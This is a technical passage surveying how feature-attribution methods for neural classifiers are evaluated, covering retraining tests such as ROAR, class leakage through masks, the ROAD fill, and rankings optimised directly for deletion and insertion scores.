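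How far feature effects depart from additivity depends on the model as well as the task. Ancona and colleagues trained two networks on the same film reviews, and both reached 87.3% accuracy. In the shallow network, all the attribution methods agreed, and their sums matched the changes in output almost perfectly for nearly every n. Each word's contribution barely depended on the other words. In the second, a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients no longer agreed. Non-additive effects are a small concern for the first network but a serious one for the second, and a user could not tell this from accuracy alone.

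### A fault of the test or a fact about the model

The outputs along a deletion curve are correct as measurements. Once the applicant has lost the job, losing the guarantor does not lower the output any further. It is a mistake, however, to treat this lack of change as the guarantor's importance, or to treat the lowest area under the curve as proof of the correct ranking. Hama and colleagues hold a similar view of the conflict between the area and the Shapley value. They regard neither as an error, since the two are defined differently, and they think each can reasonably serve as a rough substitute for the other.

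This is right about the definitions but gives little help to someone using the test to choose between attributions. The order a, c, b lowers the score as fast as possible, but it does not show how much each feature contributed, because it puts a first and b last although the two are interchangeable. A test that ranks this order first measures how fast the score falls, not the quality of an attribution meant to divide credit fairly.

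Feature attribution can also have sensible aims other than dividing credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* questions whether an average over all sets of other features is a meaningful summary when people care more about some of the comparisons than others. Its example is a product of independent features, each with a mean of zero. Every feature gets the same Shapley value, so inputs of 10 and 0.1 each get half the credit for an output of 1, which the paper considers uninformative. But if removed features are replaced with their means, removing either factor takes the output to zero, so a deletion test also scores every order the same. Both methods reflect the fact that neither factor is more important relative to that reference.

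*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines how well one score per feature can predict the effect of adding or removing every possible set of features. For simple products and sums of products, its computed lower bounds on the total error grow exponentially with the number of features. Scoring groups of features can reduce the error to zero. In the lender's model, two scores reproduce all eight outputs: 0.6 for c, and 1 for the pair a and b, which counts only when both are present.

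The exponential growth overstates the problem, because the number of sets also doubles with each added feature. Take a product of d features that all equal 1, where removing any feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. If each feature gets a score of 2/d, the average error per set is about 0.25 for 10 features and only 0.08 for 100. The average is low because most sets contain about half of the features, and their scores correctly sum to roughly 1. The error is much larger for very small sets. The first step of a deletion curve removes only one feature, so with 100 features the score is 0.02 while the actual drop is 1.

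Even an additional score for each pair of features may not be enough to show how they act together. Oh compares two models with features that are equally likely to be high or low in the training data. One model outputs 1 if either feature is high, and both are high in the input. The other outputs 1 only if both are high, and one is low in the input. The Shapley interaction is −0.25 in both cases, although in the first either high feature is enough to produce the output, and in the second the low feature stops the high one from having an effect. Oh therefore adds a label for how each feature acts, such as "redundant" or "gated" (switched off by another feature). In random forests trained on four tabular data sets, 45–57% of pairs of entries with nearly equal Shapley values had different labels. This figure covers only the roughly one quarter of entries that had a relevant effect and a label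 that stayed stable under resampling. The labels are also imperfect. In tests with known answers, Oh's method recognised redundant features 74% of the time and gated ones 76% of the time.

An attribution can rank features usefully even when its scores do not add up. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) tested an attribution on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The scores did not sum to the change in output, but the ranking beat random orders for 91% of the predicted tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the discrepancy was only weakly correlated with the ranking's advantage over random order (−0.26 and −0.22). An exact total does not guarantee a good ranking either, since the Shapley values for the lender's model add up exactly but their deletion score is worse than chance.

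A tester can get a first indication of the problem by comparing the sum of all single-deletion effects with the total fall in output. For the lender's model, the sum is 2.6 and the fall is 1.6. An excess like this suggests complementarity. For max(a, b), the sum is 0 and the fall is 1, and a shortfall like this suggests redundancy or saturation. If the two numbers match, the features may still interact, because the two kinds of interaction can cancel. In ab + max(c, d) with all four features equal to 1, both numbers are 2, although all four effects depend on the order of removal.

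## What retraining fixes and what it leaves

Interactions would distort a removal test even if the model were familiar with every altered input. Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem, and the best-known remedy is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues call this test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model on the original data and compute an attribution for every input in the training set and the test set.
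2. In each input, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked features, such as 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new model of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times and average the results, because training runs vary. Then return to step 2 with a larger share.

A larger fall in accuracy after retraining counts in favour of the attribution. The retrained model can learn to treat mean-coloured pixels as uninformative because they appear throughout its training data. Each point on the curve comes from a different set of models, and the model being explained is used only to produce the pixel ranking.

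### The 2019 finding

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. In a companion test, they kept those shares and removed the rest. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each of the 540 resulting data sets, or 2,700 in all. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which only detects edges.

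Three basic methods that had appeared to work without retraining did worse than random order with it, on every data set and at every level of removal: the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They also did no better than the edge detector. The gap to random order was widest at 90% removal, where the three methods were within about 5 points of one another on each data set.

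Averaging 15 noisy maps with SmoothGrad did not help. Two close relatives did far better than random order: squared SmoothGrad, which averages the squares of the noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average. Since the average was small for many images, the two methods give nearly the same map. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, but did not settle why they did so well.

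Many readers took the result as evidence against the basic methods. Later work suggests that much of it may have come from the test.

### A different model, redundant pixels and the cost

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or other pixels contain the same information.

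This is plausible for a single attribution, but it does not make comparisons between attributions safe. Suppose a network relies on a clue that allows 90% accuracy and does not use another that would allow 95%. A correct attribution ranks the first clue at the top. If the tester removes that clue, a new network may learn to use the second and reach 95%. If a wrong attribution ranks the second clue at the top, the tester removes that one instead, and the new network reaches 90% using the first. The wrong attribution then gets the better ROAR score.

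Redundancy also becomes a bigger problem with retraining, because a new network can learn to use a copy that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues answer that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. Such a drop shows that a redundant group existed, but not which copy the original network used, and two attributions that rank the copies differently can score the same.

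Redundant information in photographs most often comes from neighbouring pixels. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and an estimate of Shapley values, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps scored best. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed the maps of their own, more detailed method, it caught up with those two.

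Smoothing an attribution map makes the removed region more contiguous, which leaves fewer neighbouring pixels from which a retrained network could recover the missing content. ROAR can therefore favour methods that highlight contiguous regions, even though smoothing adds no information about the network. Tests without retraining can instead favour methods that highlight scattered pixels.

The least disputed objection to retraining is the amount of computation it takes. The tester must compute an attribution for every training image (1.28 million for ImageNet) and train several new networks for each method and level. Hooker and colleagues accept this because retraining separates the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests, but note that researchers have applied it only at small scale because it takes so much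 computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, uses it as a more rigorous check on a new method, but only on CIFAR-10.

### When the mask reveals the class

A mask that follows the outline of a giraffe removes every pixel of the animal but leaves a giraffe-shaped grey patch. A network trained on such images can learn that this shape means "giraffe". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) named this effect class information leakage and analysed it with mutual information in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

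The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Rong and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the accuracy of a retrained network, since more information about the class almost always allows higher accuracy. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit of information means the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

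I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which determines the ROAR result. The first term on the right is what the image adds for someone who knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. Leakage occurs when the second term is larger than the third. If the fill is easy to recognise, the mask is visible in the image, so the mitigator is zero and does not offset the information in the mask.

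Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Suppose the background is plain, both classes are equally common, and the attribution correctly marks the object. The terms, in bits, are:

| What the tester does | Image, given the mask | Mask | Mitigator | Total | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the object, grey fill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
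| Removes the object, fill matches the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Removes random pixels, grey fill, part of the object still visible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

With a grey fill, the correct attribution scores no better than random order. If random removal hid the object completely in a few images, the correct attribution would score worse than random order. A random mask contains no information about the class, so the random-ranking control has an unfair advantage over any attribution whose masks contain such information.

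To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A small network could also identify nearly every mean-coloured pixel in an altered image, so the mitigator was close to zero. When they ran ROAR on Integrated Gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad, accuracy was about 75% whether they removed 10% or 50% of the pixels, as expected if the networks relied largely on the mask.

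In LeRF order, leakage improves the score because higher accuracy counts as better. An attribution method could get a perfect score without identifying any important features, by ranking pixels so that they are removed from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. This helps explain why MoRF and LeRF disagree. For example, among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad came last in MoRF and first in LeRF.

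Leakage may be why the basic methods did worse than random order in 2019. It doesn't explain why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad succeeded, since masks that cover whole objects should also reveal the class.

### A fill that hides the mask

Rong and colleagues try to make the mask hard to see in the altered image. Their method, noisy linear imputation, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12.

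If a neighbour is missing too, the two equations depend on each other. Suppose the known neighbours contribute 0.5 to pixel p and 0.2 to the missing pixel q beside it. Then p = 0.5 + q/6 and q = 0.2 + p/6, which gives p = 0.549 and q = 0.291. A large gap gives a large system of equations, but each equation has few terms, so a computer solves the system quickly. Adding a little random noise then prevents a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact fit to the formula.

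With this fill, rankings of eight attribution methods changed little when Rong and colleagues skipped the retraining. They call the test without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". The table lists the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
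| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. The first two rows support using the faster method on both data sets. The last row is less favourable on Food-101, the larger and more realistic collection, where MoRF and LeRF rankings were unrelated under ROAD and agreed better when the mean colour replaced the removed pixels. Rong and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease and attribute it to curves so close together that small differences change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding important ones.

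Agreement between tests is also weak evidence that either is correct. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so the fill nearly restores an isolated pixel. If an attribution scatters its top pixels, replacing them therefore removes little information at each step. Picard and colleagues found the same weakness in generative inpainting. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, also object that such a fill differs from the reference value that many attributions use.

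The new fill also changed the ranking of the methods. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad came first in both orders, followed by the plain version, the squared version and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the reverse on larger photographs with a larger network.

### Features with negative scores

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) offer another explanation for the 2019 result. Many attributions give negative scores to features that lower the output for the predicted class. MoRF removes the highest-scoring features first, so the most negative ones remain until the end. At 90% removal, they may be the only features left, and they are often highly informative.

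Suppose a data set has ten classes with 100 photographs each. Long ears appear in 90 of the rabbit photographs, 30 of the dog photographs and no others. Only 25% of the photographs with long ears show a dog, so the ears score positive for "rabbit" and negative for "dog". The tester therefore removes the ears from the rabbits and leaves them on the dogs. In the altered data, long ears always mean "dog", and the mutual information between long ears and the dog class rises from 0.019 to 0.106 bits.

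Cai and colleagues call such features secondary evidence. Two separate sets of features, S₁ and S₂, are primary and secondary evidence for a class y if

I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y*) > I(S₂; y) for some other class y*.

S₂ is informative about y but more informative about y*. According to their theorem, S₂ always becomes more informative about y after removal. This is too strong, because the proof uses an approximation that holds only if few images lose the feature. With three classes of 100 images, suppose a feature appears in every image of y* and in one image of y. Before removal, its presence nearly rules out y. After removal, it remains in only one image, and its information about y falls from 0.23 bits to 0.005. The rabbit example shows that removal can make S₂ more informative about y, but a tester can't assume that it always does.

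Even a feature that supports the correct class can get a negative score. Classifiers usually compute one raw score per class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" have equal raw scores without the ears, so each has a probability of 50%. The ears add 1 to the dog score and 2 to the wolf score. The probability of "dog" then falls to 1/(1 + e), or 27%, although its raw score went up. In general, this happens when a feature adds ξ to the score of y and

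1 < exp(ξ) < the average of exp(ξ*) over the other classes,

where ξ* is what the feature adds to another class's score and the average weights each class by its probability without the feature, given that y is wrong. A correct attribution of the probability then has negative scores on the object itself. An attribution of the raw score avoids this particular case, but secondary evidence can still score negative there.

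Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed, and also tried keeping only the top-ranked 10%. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this second test, which they called "keep and retrain" (KEAR). The data sets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger photographs than CIFAR-10. The numbers are percentage accuracies after full retraining.

| Data set and test | Random order | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
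|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, KEAR (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

All three methods again did worse than random order under ROAR, although Integrated Gradients nearly matched it on STL-10. The clearest example is SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, where a new network reached 83.5% accuracy on the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels and 84.2% on the lowest-ranked tenth, compared with 63.3% on a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking contained informative pixels, but ROAR had removed pixels from only one end. On MNIST, the lowest-ranked pixels of a 7 could look like a 1, and those of a 9 like a 4.

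The simplest correction is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In one illustrated case with Integrated Gradients, this brought accuracy to 6 points below the accuracy after random removal. The masks this ranking produces also outline the object, so leakage alone is unlikely to explain the poor results of the signed ranking.

This also changes how to interpret the 2019 comparison. Squares and variances are never negative, so Hooker and colleagues had in effect tested squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad by the size of the scores and the basic methods by their sign. Their results partly confirm this, since squaring a single map lifted the basic methods slightly above random order. But the sign does not explain why squared SmoothGrad did far better still. Zhang and colleagues' smoothing experiment suggests that solid regions could be part of the reason.

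### Keeping the top features and training less

Ranking features by the size of their scores still leaves redundant features with low scores in place, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top features. An attribution then has to find only a set of features sufficient for good accuracy, not every informative feature in the image. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed this test because all the methods scored close together. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed better at separating methods only because the comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores.

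They also propose versions that need less computation. The tester can fine-tune the original network on altered images, using 20% of the training set, instead of training from scratch. The version that needs the least computation, KAFT-C ("keep and fine-tune, classification head"), uses 10% of the training set and adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The other layers keep their original weights, so the test stays closer to the network being explained.

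Cai and colleagues estimate a 100-fold speed-up over full retraining, based on using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. In their small experiments, the number of passes fell from 30, 80 and 300 to 10, so the same calculation gives speed-ups from 30-fold on MNIST to 300-fold on STL-10.

This saving comes with lower accuracy on perturbed images. When 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images were removed in random order, accuracy was 63% after full retraining, 42% after fine-tuning all layers and 19% after fine-tuning only the last layer, compared with 10% for guessing. The images therefore still contained plenty of information that the frozen layers could not extract. Because KAFT-C keeps most of the original network, it also keeps much of that network's inaccuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

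On ImageNet, the test did separate the methods. These are KAFT-C accuracies in per cent, where higher is better:

| Ranking | ResNet-50, half removed | ResNet-50, 90% removed | Swin transformer, half removed | Swin transformer, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 38.1 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 8.0 |
| Gradient map | 32.4 | 13.1 | 43.3 | 7.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.9 | 18.1 | 42.0 | 27.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50.1 | 24.7 | 52.0 | 9.9 |
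| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 56.1 | 35.6 | 68.5 | 42.9 |

Integrated Gradients did well on the ResNet-50 but was barely better than random order on the transformer at 90% removal. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradients along its straight path may come mostly from a saturated region, or that interactions between features may cancel out along the path. Adding noise varies the path, which would explain the better results in the last row.

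Cai and colleagues support their tests by noting that Integrated Gradients usually wins, as they expected from theory. This is partly circular, because the tests are meant to find out which method is best. Integrated Gradients also has an advantage, since its reference input is the same as the fill. Keeping the top features is a LeRF test, in which leakage raises the score, so when a network reaches 99% on MNIST from a tenth of the pixels, the shape of the kept region may account for part of the result. Freezing the inner layers probably limits what the network can learn from such shapes, but nobody has measured by how much.

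### Training once on random masks

Retraining causes leakage only if the masks are related to the class. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) avoids such masks by training the network once, with random pixels and random small squares set to zero in half of the training batches. Because these masks do not depend on the class or on any attribution, training does not teach the network to associate a mask with a class. The same network is then used for both the attributions and an ordinary removal test.

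The augmentation lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101 and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10. It also made MoRF curves fall more slowly, as they should if part of the earlier fall was an artefact. The LeRF curves for signed attributions first rose and then fell. The rise coincided with the removal of pixels that had negative scores, as expected when evidence against the class disappears. In the network without augmentation, the output fell from the start.

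Brocki and Chung score each method by the area between its LeRF and MoRF curves. On Food-101, the results were:

| Ranking | Ordinary training | Training with random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, by size | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

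Squared SmoothGrad, a winner in 2019, had the highest score with ordinary training, but with augmentation the signed methods scored far higher. Every method also beat random order, unlike in ROAR. Part of the advantage of signed scores comes from the measure, because only a signed ranking can begin a LeRF test with the pixels that lower the output. The two columns come from different networks, so the jump from 11.6 to 67.7 may be partly because the augmented network is easier to explain.

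This remedy suits someone who has not yet trained the model. If the model is already in use, the tester would have to replace it or explain a substitute. Brocki and Chung also warn that training with random masks protects only against random damage. An attribution can select pixels in patterns that never occur at random, and a mask shaped like an obelisk may still lead the model to classify the image as one.

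In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) reduce this mismatch by making the test resemble the training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on images with parts removed at random, up to a set share of the input. During the test, they remove a random selection of the top-ranked features, never exceeding that share. For example, if an input has 1,000 features and the limit is 10%, they test the 300 top-ranked features by removing at most 100 of them at a time. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to a good attribution, which gave them a known order of quality. Their test recovered this order better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. The fine-tuned copy still differs from the original model, but the same copy can be used to test every attribution.

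*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes Counterfactual Training to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but notes that this is not guaranteed to remove the influence of the random seed and the model's built-in tendencies.

### A question about the data

Full retraining removes the mismatch between training and test inputs, which also prevents the sudden drop in performance that occurs when an ordinary network is tested on grey-speckled photographs. It does not make feature effects additive. It also introduces distortions that a fixed model largely avoids, because a new network can learn the class from the outline of a mask, from low-scoring features or from duplicate features that the original network did not use.

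These distortions arise because ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the data. Brocki and Chung point out that this generally differs from how much of the information used by the original model has been removed. For example, the original model needed the suppressors in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data to cancel noise, but ROAR showed no loss when they were removed. Cai and colleagues similarly argue that ROAR tests whether an attribution finds every feature relevant to the task, but a correct explanation of a model that uses only some of those features cannot find them all.

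Some purposes call for a test of the data rather than of a particular model. An organisation that wants to hide people's identities in photographs needs to know whether someone could train a new network to recover them, so any clue in the outline of the mask should count. But a hospital that wants to know why its current classifier flagged a scan needs to test that classifier, and the accuracy of a newly trained one is only indirect evidence.

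## Rankings optimised for the deletion score

Whereas ROAR changes the model for a fixed ranking, another approach is to keep the model fixed and search for the ranking with the best deletion score. The score depends only on the order of the features, so the search does not rely on any existing attribution method. The ranking it finds shows what scores well on the test.

### Searching through the orders

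An image divided into 49 patches has 49!, or about 6 × 10⁶², possible orders. Greedy search, the simplest shortcut, tries removing each remaining patch, keeps the removal that lowers the output most, and repeats. It finds the best order if the model is additive. If patches interact, it can miss the best order because it always takes the largest immediate drop, even when a smaller one would allow larger drops later.

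Take f = 3 · max(a, b) + c, with all features equal to 1 and zeros as replacements. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, so greedy search starts with c. The outputs are then 4, 3, 3 and 0, which give an area of 8. Removing a and b first gives 4, 4, 1 and 0, an area of 7. Beam search that keeps two partial orders would find this better order, because it would keep the order starting with a as well as the one starting with c, and removing b second would then lower the output to 1.

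Simulated annealing works on complete orders instead. It swaps two patches at random and keeps the new order if the score improves. Early on it also keeps many swaps that make the score worse, which lets it escape from orders that no single swap improves.

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, argue that finding the ranking with the best possible deletion score is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Their proof sets the model's output at each step equal to the distance between two consecutive cities on a route. The proof fails because the output depends only on which patches are missing. Removing patches 1 and 2 in either order leaves the same image, but the distance to the next city depends on which of the two came last. The problem is still hard for a search that can only query the model. If the output is 1 for every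 set of missing patches except one unknown set of 24, for which it is 0, the search may have to try all 6.3 × 10¹³ sets of that size.

### TRACE

Wang and Wang call their method TRACE, for "trajectory importance". It uses simulated annealing with 5,000 random swaps to minimise the MoRF area, maximise the LeRF area or maximise the difference between the two. They tested it on a ResNet-18 with the first 200 ImageNet validation images. The scores below are LeRF minus MoRF, summed over the steps, with removed inputs set to zero. The highest conceivable score is 48.

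| Ranking | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10.3 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 14.5 | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.2 | 0.005 |
| Greedy search | 27.1 | 0.7 |
| TRACE, 100 swaps | 28.4 | 4 |
| TRACE, 5,000 swaps | 31.7 | 201 |

TRACE also came first on five other networks and with mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Existing attributions are thus far from what the score allows.

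The evidence that TRACE is almost optimal is a bound measured on a smaller problem, although the paper describes this near-optimality as guaranteed. With 16 patches there are only 65,536 possible sets, so Wang and Wang could find the set of each size whose deletion lowers the output most. The outputs for these sets form a curve that no deletion order can beat, and TRACE nearly matched it. The same 65,536 outputs would have been enough to compute the exact optimum. The best order for deleting a set of patches begins with the best order for one of its subsets with one patch fewer, so a computer can build up the answer set by set. Wang and Wang could not compute the bound for the 49 patches used in the main comparison.

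The bound can use a different set of patches at each size, so the small gap also implies that the best sets are nearly nested. With patches this large, interactions between them therefore did little to prevent a single ranking from being best at every size.

### What the best orders look like

The best orders were harder to interpret when the patches were small. Wang and Wang show a photograph of a crane that the network classified with almost complete confidence. When they divided it into 16 patches, the order optimised for MoRF removed meaningful parts of the picture first, but with 196 patches the map looked like noise.

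Wang and Wang then scored each optimised order on the other test. Orders optimised for LeRF also did well in MoRF, but orders optimised for MoRF did extremely badly in LeRF, because removing the patches they ranked last also made the output fall quickly. Wang and Wang conclude that MoRF encourages a search for unfamiliar inputs. In LeRF, the search has to keep the output high, so damage to the input counts against an order. They recommend using LeRF or the difference between the LeRF and MoRF scores, with large patches in either case.

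The failed LeRF test alone does not establish this, because the order with the best deletion area can also come last in the insertion test when every input is ordinary, as it does in the lender's model ab + 0.6c. The effect of patch size is better evidence of damage. When Wang and Wang removed patches at random and filled them with zeros, the class probability fell faster with smaller patches for the same share of the image removed.

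They also found that zeros and blurring gave more similar results as the patches grew, and inferred that large patches solve the problems with both fills. But two fills can give similar results even if both are flawed. The similar top scores with different fills are also weak evidence, because TRACE apparently searched for a new order for each fill, so the top scores may have come from different orders.

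### Networks that learn the ranking

Searching for 200 seconds per image is too slow for everyday use. Two methods from 2026 instead train a second network to produce a good ranking in one pass, without changing the model it explains.

Sorting hinders this training because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the order unchanged, which provides no gradient. *Learn to Rank* replaces the sorted order with a table of numbers between 0 and 1 for how strongly each region belongs at each rank. Adding up each region's numbers for the first k ranks gives a soft mask for the top k regions. The training loss is the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve, each estimated from 16 points.

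The paper warns that optimising single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the model's architecture. During training, the method therefore ranks whole squares 8 to 32 pixels wide, varies the size and position of the grid, and penalises isolated peaks. Training for one vision transformer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards, after which each map took 0.016 seconds. Averaged over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills, the deletion area was 0.138, compared with 0.142 for the best existing method, TIS, which removes groups of patches from the transformer's input. TIS had the better insertion area (0.638 against 0.611). Three further training steps on the test image improved the new method's deletion area to 0.122 and its insertion area to 0.649, both better than those of TIS.

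The insertion area is an average over all numbers of retained pixels. Møller and colleagues use this in their method, Ra-NEM, which draws six such numbers for each training image, keeps that many top-ranked pixels each time, and rewards the ranking if the class probability stays high. It adds random noise to the scores so that different orders are tried during training, and varies the fill for the other pixels between zeros, a blur and noise. Training on 10,000 images took 12 to 16 minutes per model.

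Ra-NEM had the highest insertion area minus deletion area on three of four networks, for example 0.607 against 0.568 for RISE on a ResNet-50. On VGG16 it came fifth, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE, so optimising a ranking for the score does not guarantee a good score. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes picks the wrong region because it predicts a ranking without checking the model's output on altered copies of the image.

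### Explanation or weak spot

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone who accepts the score as a measure of quality would not optimise it directly. They used beam search to find high-scoring word rankings for a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their score is the AOPC for deleting the top words minus a similar measure of the loss when only the top words remain. Beam search scored 0.720, greedy search 0.697, LIME 0.649 and random order 0.006. Greedy search was more than ten times as fast as LIME. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* had already proposed searching for sets of words that optimise the same two quantities.

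Wang and Wang add that an optimised order has a plain meaning, which many attribution scores lack, because hiding the patches it identifies changes the prediction and keeping them preserves it. The order can also expose real faults in a network. They trained one network on bird photographs in which water birds almost always appeared over water, and another on a balanced mixture. For a test photograph of a water bird over water, the optimised order kept the coastline longest for the first network and the bird's wings longest for the second.

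Cai and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from TRACE. In their view, it shows that optimising the score can produce rankings that change the prediction as much as possible but no longer reflect how the model behaves, which is the purpose of an explanation.

A simple calculation supports this concern. Suppose 49 patches are equally important, but the unfamiliarity of each altered image shifts the model's output by a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. For a ranking fixed in advance, these errors average out to zero. Greedy search, however, picks the lowest of 49 outputs at its first step, which is on average 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. The output therefore starts about 0.045 too low, and the search makes a similar selection at later steps, which gives it a better deletion score than the fixed ranking even though the patches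 are equally important.

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) presents SHAPE, a method that meets formal criteria for a valid explanation but is designed to fool removal tests. SHAPE outscored Grad-CAM and was comparable to RISE.

A single image can often support either view. In one photograph of a snake, TRACE kept a small bump on the ground until nearly the end. Wang and Wang suggest that the network mistakes the bump for part of a snake. The order reveals a real error if the network also makes this mistake in the intact photograph, but if the mistake occurs only when grey squares surround the bump, the order describes the altered images.

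Calling the best-scoring order right by definition is not enough without a separate reason to care about the score. Zhou and Shah themselves point out that every attribution method is optimal under some score, such as one that measures the distance to that method's own output. The deletion area matters to someone who wants to know which patches to hide to change a prediction. But it is only indirect evidence of what the model relied on in the intact image, and optimising it makes that evidence weaker.

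### Changing one part of the test

If an order scores best because it removes what the model needs, it should keep much of its lead when the removed parts are filled with a different value. *Learn to Rank* has the data to check this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. It includes MDA, a 2025 method that optimises the order of patches separately for each image. The usual score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, and it uses a blurred fill for insertion and a black fill for deletion. ROAD uses noisy linear imputation and reports LeRF minus MoRF.

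| Method | Optimised for the score? | Usual score | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | No | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | No | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | Yes, image by image | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| *Learn to Rank* | Yes, by training | 0.716 | 0.555 |

The two methods that were not optimised lose about 0.02 each, while MDA loses 0.126 and falls behind TIS. The learned ranking still comes first on ROAD, which the paper presents as a sign that the advantage generalises, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. Linear imputation partly restores scattered pixels, which may put the learned pixel maps at a disadvantage. This is less likely to explain MDA's loss, because MDA ranks whole patches.

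Ra-NEM did better with fills it had not been trained on. On a ConvNeXt network, Møller and colleagues trained one version with noise as the only fill and tested it with zeros and a blur. It scored 0.465, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three fills. Its lead over RISE still depended on the fill used in the test, at 0.199 with zeros and 0.063 with a blur.

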